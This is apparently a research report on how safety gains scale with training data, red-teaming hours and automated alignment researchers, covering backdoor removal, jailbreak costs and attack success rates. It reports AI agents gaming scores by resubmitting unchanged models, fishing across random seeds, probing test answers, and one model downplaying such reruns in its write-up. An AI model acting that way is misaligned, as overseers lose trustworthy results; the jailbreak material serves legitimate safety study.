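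Canale instead measured how many examples it takes to reach a fixed target. In 67 runs on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models needed fewer examples to stop giving false answers or expressing risky dispositions, such as a wish for power. Canale also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Training with 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size tested when the safety data included the trigger, but without the trigger in the data, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of five sizes. The early plateaus in the table may therefore apply only to failures that the training examples reveal.

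For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, there are before-and-after comparisons but few real dose-response curves. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. When another AI model rewrote each harmful request up to ten times, 42 per cent of the attacks succeeded after training on example answers, 75 per cent after training on preferences between answers, and 79 per cent after reinforcement learning. These stages have different objectives, so more training does not necessarily mean more safety effort.

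They also tested a Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning aimed specifically at safety. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98 to 75 per cent, but the success rate of an attack that searches for harmful suffixes rose from 36 to 67 per cent. An investigator who tested only one of these attacks and assumed the result held for the other would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

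Since the Bartoldson study, which used millions of images, many experiments have used a few thousand training examples or fewer, and researchers now often report over-refusal alongside safety. Safety improves faster in the newer studies, but this doesn't show that it has become easier to achieve, because many of them test fixed sets of harmful requests, which are easier to defend against than the attacks Bartoldson and Howe tailored to each input.

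### Scaling a method or replacing it

All these experiments keep the method the same at every dose, so they can estimate the return to scaling a known method but not the return to looking for a better one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests how much a better method can matter. A standard method using all the data left a model giving harmful answers 58.5 per cent of the time. A method that presents the same kind of data in stages reduced this to 24.4 per cent with half the data. Using all the data reduced it only slightly further, to 23.2 per cent.

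A researcher who tested only the staged method would have found that doubling the data brought almost no improvement. Changing the method brought a 34-point improvement, but the experiment did not record how many researcher hours it took to find the new method, or how many other ideas failed first. A funder would need those figures to predict what more research would produce, and experiments with automated researchers can provide them.

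Scaling curves can still help direct research. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the first report from the Howe project, proposes using them to separate problems that larger models will solve anyway from problems that need new algorithms. Bartoldson and colleagues put robust image classification in the second group. A flat curve is a good reason to look for a new method, but it doesn't show how hard one will be to find.

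### What can still distort the curve

Tuning can favour some budgets over others. If researchers choose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) at a small budget and keep it for large ones, returns will seem to fall faster than they do. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for good settings at several dataset sizes. In the Howe data that Canale reanalysed, the smallest models received 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably exaggerated how much training the small models needed. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared one training recipe, the exponent was 0.25 instead of 0.60, but its interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

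Data and compute often rise together as well. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) varied the number of training pairs from 100 to 63,094 but kept the training schedule fixed, so larger datasets generally also received more compute. Its curves show the practical effect of using more data with a given training recipe, but not how much the data alone contributed.

If attacks stay fixed while defences grow, the returns look too high. Models can learn to resist the particular attack used in training, and a real attacker would switch to another. In Howe's experiments, no model trained against text added at the end of an input reliably resisted text added at the beginning. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, though the reported failure rates for most of those defences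 had been near zero. A better design gives the attacker a larger budget and a choice of methods at every level of defensive training.

Trends measured on small models can be a poor guide to large ones. Suppose the amount of training needed to correct a failure in a model of size N is 9 × N^0.5 + N, where the two terms reflect causes that grow at different rates. Around N = 1, the total grows roughly as N^0.55. Extending that trend to N = 10,000 predicts about 1,600, but the true value is 10,900 because the faster-growing term is now much the larger of the two. There are signs of this in Canale's data, where the exponent for risky dispositions was 0.48 across all sizes and 0.71 among models of 3 billion parameters or more. An apparent effect of size may also be due to something else. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that earlier safety training,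 not size, protected larger chat models from becoming harmful during reinforcement learning.

Random differences between training runs add further error. The first Howe report found that they could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of a tenfold increase. In Canale's pilot, a single run at 72 billion parameters suggested that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had become much harder to correct. Two more runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, and the apparent increase in difficulty disappeared. Canale also calculates that five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range can estimate an exponent to within 0.1 only if the measurements scatter by no more than about 11 per cent around the fitted line. The typical scatter in the spam data was a factor of 1.8.

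### Cost

Canale's pilot used 68 GPU-hours (hours of use of a single AI chip), which cost about $200 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Running 10²² operations would take one chip about nine months and cost roughly $20,000 at the chip speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume in their long-range estimate. Chips rarely run at full speed, so $60,000 is more realistic, excluding salaries. Bartoldson's team worked at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, and Howe's was led from the nonprofit FAR.AI.

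University groups and individuals can run useful versions of these experiments on models whose parameters are public. Larger studies are harder for them. Gleave said in 2024 that a nonprofit like FAR.AI could not afford the next increase in scale for adversarial training. For the strongest closed models, only the developers have both the versions without safety training and the training systems needed to vary the amount of it.

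## Experiments that vary the red-teaming budget

A company can also vary how many hours people or AI agents spend attacking a model before release. Red-teaming can measure how strong a model's safeguards are, for example by showing that experts need seven hours to defeat them. It can also improve the model if the company repairs the flaws that the testers find. A funder needs to know how much harder the repaired model is to defeat, but most published numbers measure only the effort needed to find a failure.

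### Flaw-discovery curves

Suppose testers find 20 flaws in a program in the first 100 hours and 10 more in the next 100. Since the 1970s, software engineers have used reliability growth models to predict how many more will turn up. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number found by time t is

a × (1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the total number of flaws and b is the rate at which testers come across each one. The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Fitted to this example, it puts the total at 40, nearly all of them found by hour 1,000. The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that testers find the most conspicuous flaws first, so each repair lowers the failure rate by less than the one before:

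(1/θ) × ln(1 + λθt)

Here λ is the failure rate at the start and θ is how quickly that rate falls with each repair. This curve fits the same two observations exactly, so 200 hours of testing cannot show which model is right. But this curve predicts 59 flaws by hour 1,000 and 106 by hour 10,000.

Evidence from automated testing favours the logarithmic shape. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it fail. Böhme and Falk's *Fuzzing* (2020) analysed more than four processor-years of this testing on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding each additional flaw in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor, and on some programs returns fell even faster. The paper simulated larger fleets by dividing recorded discovery times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines cooperate perfectly, so real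 fleets would need more machines. The other main result, that twice the machines find the same flaws in half the time, follows directly from that assumption.

The explanation is that some flaws are far harder to hit than others. If flaw i has a probability pᵢ of showing up on any one attempt, the expected number found in n attempts is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term rises from near zero to near one when n is around 1/pᵢ. A one-in-a-thousand flaw typically appears after about a thousand attempts, and a one-in-a-million flaw after about a million. If there are similar numbers of flaws at each order of magnitude of pᵢ, the curve is logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument about fields of dissimilar problems. The curve is not logarithmic if all the flaws are equally easy to find or only one is left.

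Even on this curve, more testing prevents many accidents but does little to stop attackers whose budgets grow as fast as the testers'. Suppose each tenfold increase in testing finds ten more flaws and every repair works. If ordinary users' requests resemble the testers' attempts, their chance of hitting an unrepaired flaw falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of test attempts, so ten times as much testing removes about 90 per cent of the remaining accidents. But an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did can expect to find about three new flaws, however many attempts that is. To reduce that expected number to 0.05, the testers would have to make about 86 times as many attempts as the attacker.

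Better methods change the curve. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, several replied that improving the fuzzer would help more than adding machines. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the discovery rate as falling with time t as t^(−α), where α = 1 gives the logarithmic curve. For a simple type of fuzzer, α was between 2 and 4, and discoveries practically stopped after a few months. For the combined participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, α was about 0.4, which means that doubling the time raises the total found by about half. A crowd probably keeps finding flaws for longer because its members try different things and new people join, so its curve may partly reflect growing effort.

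### What a failure costs on current models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests involving biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the later model's.

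Two timings are weak evidence about the size of the improvement. If testers find working attacks at a constant random rate, an observed ratio of 40 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600, at the 95 per cent level. A publicly known weakness was enough to attack the earlier model, while the later one required a new method, which makes a real improvement more likely. The gain may be confined to biology, though. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

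UK AISI attributes differences in safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them. General capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness between models in a public attack contest. This makes effort a plausible explanation, but AISI does not report how much effort each company made, so nobody can use its figures to estimate how much added effort improves safeguards.

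Other groups measure the cost of finding a failure in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' models in July 2026, using the same publicly known methods on each. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
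|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. It also warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so a determined attacker might need much less than $14,000.

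Measuring attacks by the compute they use makes different kinds easier to compare. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the arithmetic operations used by the attacker, the target model and the AI judge that scores each answer. They tested a Qwen3 model before and after safety training. After training, the compute needed for a 50 per cent success rate was 43 per cent higher for the rewriting attack and 16 per cent higher for another, while the suffix attack became easier. The compute needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so a single average is a poor guide to the least an attacker would need.

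Bounty programmes supply many more attacker hours than a small expert team does. In one that Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. With no successes in 3,000 hours, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks is about one per 1,000 hours of similar effort. However, the prototype also refused many harmless requests.

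### Evidence on repairs

Companies do fix the flaws that red-teamers find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, and says the company reproduces, mitigates and retests those reported to it. UK AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. These figures measure effort and flaws found, but they don't show how much safer the models became.

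Repeated testing of the same company's models comes closer to such an experiment. AISI defeated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours. OpenAI then updated them, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, Penligent, a security company, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If AISI published the hours it needed in each round, an analyst could see whether the repairs made new attacks take longer to find.

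In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the refusal rate rose from 59 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5 per cent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also introduced new training techniques between the two models, so the change cannot be credited to red-teaming. Progress can also differ between areas. Timm and colleagues found that expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

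### A randomised red-teaming experiment

A direct test would vary only the number of red-teaming hours:

1. The company makes 24 copies of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and sets aside six for each dose: 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of red-teaming.
2. The organisers recruit testers from a single pool and randomly assign them to copies. Every team works over the same few weeks, so a larger dose means more people, not a later finish.
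3. A separate group repairs the flaws in each copy by the same written procedure. The copies with no red-teaming receive a similar amount of ordinary safety training, so that extra training alone cannot explain a difference.
4. A fresh team, which does not know the doses, attacks every copy for 100 hours.
5. The organisers count the distinct failures, weight them by severity, and check how often each copy refuses harmless requests. They register the main measure and the analysis before anyone starts.

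The copies are identical at the start, so randomisation only needs to balance differences between testers. Six copies per dose are better than one because a single team may be unusually skilled or lucky, especially in the 10-hour group, where one person might do all the work.

The results in this table are invented. The fourth column divides each fall in failures by the extra red-teaming hours behind it.

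| Red-teaming hours | Flaws repaired | Failures found per 100 hours by the fresh team | Reduction per extra hour of red-teaming | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | | 4% |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.067 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 7 | 0.0033 | 9% |

The fresh team finds 6 fewer failures after the step to 100 hours, but only 3 fewer after the step to 1,000. This slowdown doesn't appear in the number of flaws repaired, which rises by about a dozen with each tenfold increase in hours after the first ten. On average, an hour of red-teaming in the first ten removes 120 times as many failures from the fresh team's count as an hour in the last 900. At $200 an hour, each failure removed costs $500 in the first step and $60,000 in the last. Over that last step, doubling the red-teaming hours reduces failures by about 10 per cent.

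Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more testing and bug management with the cost of responding to flaws that testing would have prevented. By that reasoning, the last 900 hours could still be worthwhile if one failure might cause enormous harm. But the company would also have to count the rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 5 to 9 per cent, as a drawback.

Even with six copies per group, the benefit of increasing red-teaming from 100 to 1,000 hours would remain uncertain. The fresh team would find about 60 failures in total in the 100-hour group and 42 in the 1,000-hour group, a reduction of 3 failures per 100 hours. If only chance affects the counts, the 95 per cent interval for that reduction runs from −0.3 to 6.3. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true reduction of 3 would require about 15 copies per group, and more if the teams differ much in skill.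 Six copies per group would be enough to show the overall decline from 20 failures per 100 hours to 7.

### What could distort the result

Differences in skill can outweigh differences in hours. In the FAR.AI tests, the share of candidate attacks that worked rose from 6 to 77 per cent on Grok 4.5 and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro when experts chose the attacks. Working methods matter too, and *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers evidence that a breadth-first process makes teams of human bug-hunters more effective. Organisers should therefore assign people at random and give all teams the same working method.

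Learning between groups is harder to prevent, because all the copies come from one checkpoint and an attack on one may work on the rest. If teams share discoveries during the red-teaming stage, the groups become more alike and the effect of extra hours looks smaller than it is. In the final test, someone who has already defeated one copy will be faster on the next. To avoid this, organisers could assign each tester a single copy, then replay every successful attack on all 24. AI testers are useful here because organisers can start each one from the same state, with no memory of the other copies.

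Repairs may block only the reported attack. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. An experiment should report separate results for old attacks, close variants of the repaired attacks, and new attacks. If the model improved greatly on old attacks but not at all on new ones, that would mean the extra hours had only increased the number of known attacks it blocks.

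As in the training experiments, the final attackers must be free to adapt, which here includes switching from a well-defended subject to a less defended one. Even then, the experiment could not show what happens when an attacker gives up on one company's model and tries another's.

### Cost and willingness

The version with six copies per dose needs 6,660 hours of red-teaming and 2,400 hours of final testing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) assumes that expert time costs $100 to $250 an hour, which would put the total at $0.9 million to $2.3 million. With 15 copies per dose, the total would be $2.3 million to $5.7 million. Checking and repairing flaws would cost extra. The paper also describes a search for security flaws in the Firefox browser, in which about five reports were submitted for every flaw accepted. On the paper's assumptions, checking the reports costs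 $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw, possibly more than finding it.

Automated red-teaming would be cheaper. Testing six copies of the model at each of three budgets (100, 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours per copy) would take 66,600 GPU-hours, or about $200,000 at $3 an hour, excluding final testing. That is less than a tenth of the GPU-hours OpenAI says it used for GPT-5.6. However, the results would apply to that automated attacker, and human experts might find different flaws.

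A large company could afford either version and already has most of what it needs, including the checkpoint, a repair process and outside testers. It would never have to release the less-tested copies, and it could use the flaws found in all of them to repair the model it does release. Some of the work would be wasted because several teams would find the same flaws. The greater obstacles are probably the shortage of skilled testers just before a launch and the embarrassment of publishing how easily a model fails. Companies may therefore prefer to run the experiment on an older model or keep the results private. Academic groups could run a smaller version on models with public parameters, but it would not test the separate monitoring systems that companies use with their own models.

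## Experiments that vary research effort with automated researchers

Experiments on training and red-teaming leave out the work of finding better methods, which takes up much of a research budget. Automated alignment researchers (AARs) can be used to study this work. An AAR is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises safety experiments without human direction at each step. With AARs, an experimenter can come close to repeating the same project with a longer deadline, which is impossible with human scientists because they remember the first attempt. The experimenter can start as many identical copies as the budget allows, stop them after a set number of hours, and get the cost from the bill.

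Two studies from 2026, both with authors at Anthropic, used automated researchers on safety problems. Both recorded the hours and costs, though neither was designed to measure the returns to effort.

### Nine agents on one problem

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

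PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the same student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the best possible score is 80, a student that scores 70 has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

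The human effort may have cost about as much as the $18,000 spent on the agents. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, which would come to $16,800 at $150 an hour, excluding compute. But the agents had the authors' code for the published methods from the start, so the score of 0.97 reflects both budgets. The study doesn't show what the agents would have achieved without that code, or what the authors would have achieved with another $18,000.

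Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also adapted a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They tried only one simple way of extracting the model's own judgements, so a more careful attempt might do better. By the production result, the $18,000 bought almost no improvement, although the PGR alone would suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

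### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce the failure in a small model. Each method could use one AI chip for about 30 minutes. After every attempt, the agents learned how much of the possible improvement it had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it improved the others.

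The researchers also kept a held-out test for each failure, hidden from the agents, to check that improvements were real. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods.

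For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents worked at once, so this took about 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at roughly $4 per agent-hour, so the agents' work would have cost about $128. Each human idea cost up to $1,200, at the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

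This comparison favours the agents, which could test and revise their methods while the researchers could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues also compared an agent's work with a company's full alignment training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of that training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released model. But the agent chose its solution using the same audit, which gave it an advantage, and the audit covered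 only those ten failures. It is also unclear how much work the agent saved, because there is no figure for the effort behind the released model's training.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Both studies tested whether human direction makes agents more productive, with different results. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and compared them with nine agents given no direction. The directed team improved faster and finished higher. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic says they still reached almost triple the human baseline.

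Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. They also ran 21 teams of five agents on jailbreaks. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. Teams with five ideas began with a wider range of methods, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. The teams with no human ideas finished highest, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

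The studies may both be right, since a vague direction leaves an agent more freedom than a detailed proposal, and all of Chen's agents could read a shared review of the literature. But Wen and colleagues compared one team with one other team, and single runs can be very misleading. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, with one run for each version, they got these results on sycophancy:

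| Version | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 23.3% |
| No sharing of findings between agents | 17.1% |
| No internet or literature review | 20.7% |
| Literature review but no internet | 29.4% |

The agents' higher productivity without internet access is more likely due to chance than to the loss of access, because Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than the gaps in the table. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on long research tasks, also found that their performance was unstable.

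If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the two versions is about 22 points with one run of each and about 4 points with 30 runs of each.

### Best scores rise even without progress

Both studies plot the best score so far against hours of work. The best of many noisy scores tends to rise even if the agents are learning nothing, so such a plot is not necessarily a response curve.

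Suppose every method closes exactly 10 per cent of the headroom, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. No method is better than the first, so more research has no effect. The expected best score still doubles:

| Methods scored | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 14.7% |
| 15 | 16.9% |
| 50 | 19.0% |
| 150 | 20.6% |

The rise is steep at first and then slows, just as it would with real diminishing returns. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the expected excess after n attempts is at most σ × √(2 ln n), so it keeps growing, but very slowly.

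An error of 4 points is plausible for benchmarks like those Chen and colleagues used, which average about 200 questions. A model that passes half of 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points in accuracy, or 7 points of headroom. Averaging three such benchmarks reduces this to about 4. The table probably overstates the bias in their study, because every method was tested on the same questions and so shared some of the error. Random differences between training runs have the opposite effect.

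In practice some methods really are better than others, so trying more of them is a real benefit of added effort. If true quality and measurement errors are both normally distributed, with variances V and U across methods, then on average a share V / (V + U) of the winner's lead over the average method is real. The same ratio shrinks an estimated elasticity when records of effort contain errors. If V and U are both 16 in the example, the best of 150 methods scores about 25 per cent on average, but its true value is about 17.5, so the search has gained 7.5 points and luck has added another 7.5. Testing the winner on fresh data removes the part of its lead that is due to luck.

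Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. The human ideas gained much less from luck, since there were only about four for each failure and the researchers trained each one three times. The bias also makes the 6.4 hours too short, because a lucky score can pass the human one before any method is actually better.

Agents also exploit noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported method. In the weak-to-strong study, agents could submit as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Some agents worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing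 one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues found that a limit on submissions prevented this only if it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Noise can't explain everything the agents achieved, since their methods also worked on tests that played no part in the search. But progress on the scored benchmarks and progress elsewhere can come apart. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran an audit in which one AI model holds conversations with the trained model and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. They audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

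| Method's rank on the scored benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Nearly all the improvement in the audit occurs between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit, or that returns are logarithmic and only look flat on this scale. Luck among the top scores would have a similar effect. In any of these cases, an analyst using only the benchmark scores could overestimate how much safety the last part of a search produced.

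### One run is one observation

Later hours also build on earlier ones. If a team makes a breakthrough in its sixth hour, every later point on the curve is higher. An analyst who treats the 150 attempts on such a curve as independent measurements will therefore be far too confident about its shape. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study shared their code, so their 800 hours also amount to one observation of a team.

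Chen and colleagues ran two longer searches in which 12 agents worked for a week on all ten failures at once in larger open models. Each method's score combines the number of failures it improved with how much headroom it closed on them.

| Time | Best score, GLM-4-32B | Best score, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| End of day 1 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Day 3 | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| Day 7 | 21.6 | 38.7 |

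Extending the search from one day to three added about 1 point for one model and 18 for the other. From day three to the end, the first model gained another 3 points, while the second gained nothing from its last 112 submissions. The curves may have different shapes because the models differ, but one run per model is not enough to distinguish that from luck.

The results also depended on the limit on how many harmless requests the models were allowed to refuse. For GLM-4-32B, the agents found a method that scored 48.0, more than twice the winning method's score, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too often. A looser limit would have made the same hours of work look much more productive.

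Averaging many runs would remove most of the luck, but the average could still be misleading. An agent that expects to have 48 hours may spend the first six on groundwork, so its progress at hour six understates what an agent with a six-hour deadline would achieve. Chen's agents could also stop early if they were no longer improving, so averaging only the runs still going at hour 40 would leave out the teams that got stuck.

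The studies are also hard to compare because their agents had different starting points. Wen's agents began with working code for earlier methods, and Chen's began with a review of the literature. An agent with a good starting point has less left to find but wastes less time finding it, so a better start could raise or lower measured returns.

### Assigning agents and hours at random

A direct test would treat each team's whole run as one observation and assign its size and deadline at random. Here is one possible set of doses, with costs at Chen and colleagues' $4 per agent-hour:

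| Agents | Hours | Agent-hours | Cost of model use per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | $96 |
| 2 | 48 | 96 | $384 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | $384 |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | $384 |
| 8 | 48 | 384 | $1,536 |

Every team would start with the same model to improve, the same code and the same saved literature review, and would know its deadline. Teams could not see one another's results. At the deadline, each team would submit one method. The organisers would retrain the model with that method, using new random seeds, and score it once on a held-out test. They would never show agents the result, so agents could not use resubmissions or probe the test to raise their scores.

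Copies of an agent are interchangeable, so randomisation matters less here than in a trial with people. It mainly protects against changes during the experiment, such as an unannounced update to the agents' model. In a related setting, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two AI models for the same eight-hour task and found that the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

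The three middle rows of the table have the same total agent-hours, split differently between number of agents and running time. If eight agents do as well in 12 hours as two do in 48, then more agents can replace calendar time, and a funder can get results sooner by paying for more agents. If the eight agents do worse, some of the work has to happen in sequence. Comparing the first and last rows shows the combined effect of sixteen times as much effort.

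Suppose the organisers ran each row 20 times, twice on each of the ten failures, and repeat runs on the same failure had a standard deviation of 8 points. They could then estimate the effect of using eight agents instead of two by comparing 40 runs with 40 others, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. If the smaller teams closed 20 per cent of the headroom on average and the larger ones 25 per cent, the elasticity with respect to the number of agents would be ln(25/20) / ln(8/2), or 0.16, with a range of very roughly 0.05 to 0.26. That would rule out returns nearly proportional to effort, but not an elasticity close to zero.

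A single run as large as Chen's, with five agents for 48 hours, would cost $960 in model use. One chip per agent at $3 an hour would add $720. The full set of 100 runs comes to 13,920 agent-hours, or about $56,000 for model use and $42,000 for chips. The weak-to-strong study cost $22 per agent-hour, including training, and at that rate the total would be about $306,000. Scoring the final methods would cost extra. A university group with a good grant could afford this on small models, but larger ones are more expensive. In the week-long searches, each agent had eight high-end chips. At $3 per chip-hour, a week of chip time for 12 agents would cost about $48,000, compared with $8,000 for model use.

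If every agent comes with its own chip, doubling the number of agents also doubles the compute for experiments, and the organisers cannot tell which of the two mattered. They could add some runs in which eight agents share two chips. If these did much worse than runs with a chip for each agent, a laboratory short of compute would gain less from extra agents than the main results imply.

The held-out test has to differ enough from the scored benchmarks to expose methods that work only on those benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0 per cent on a second and made the model worse on a third. The organisers should also use the same version of the agents' model throughout and block internet access, since an agent that can look up a newer solution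 needs less effort to reach it. The resulting elasticity would apply to that version, and a more capable model might gain more or less from extra hours.

### A harder comparison with human research

The agents in both studies mostly adapted known methods. In Chen's study, 98 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. Adapting known methods may still be useful to a company with a known flaw to fix, but the returns to inventing a new method could be very different.

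*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of capabilities research, not safety research, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a new training technique. It compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

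On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15 per cent. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing.

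Newer models did better, probably because they already knew the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique, but still fell short of the original. This suggests that the agents were limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as their ability to come up with them. The newer models' improvement also shows how knowledge of an earlier result can look like higher research productivity.

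Epoch AI's results differ from Anthropic's partly because the human standard was much higher. Wen's agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, and Chen's had to beat untested proposals, but Epoch AI's had to match a finished technique that had worked well enough to publish. This comparison is biased in favour of the humans because it uses one of their successes, while many other teams presumably spent months on ideas that failed. With one technique and so few runs, the percentages are weak evidence of how much doubling the GPU-hours would have added.

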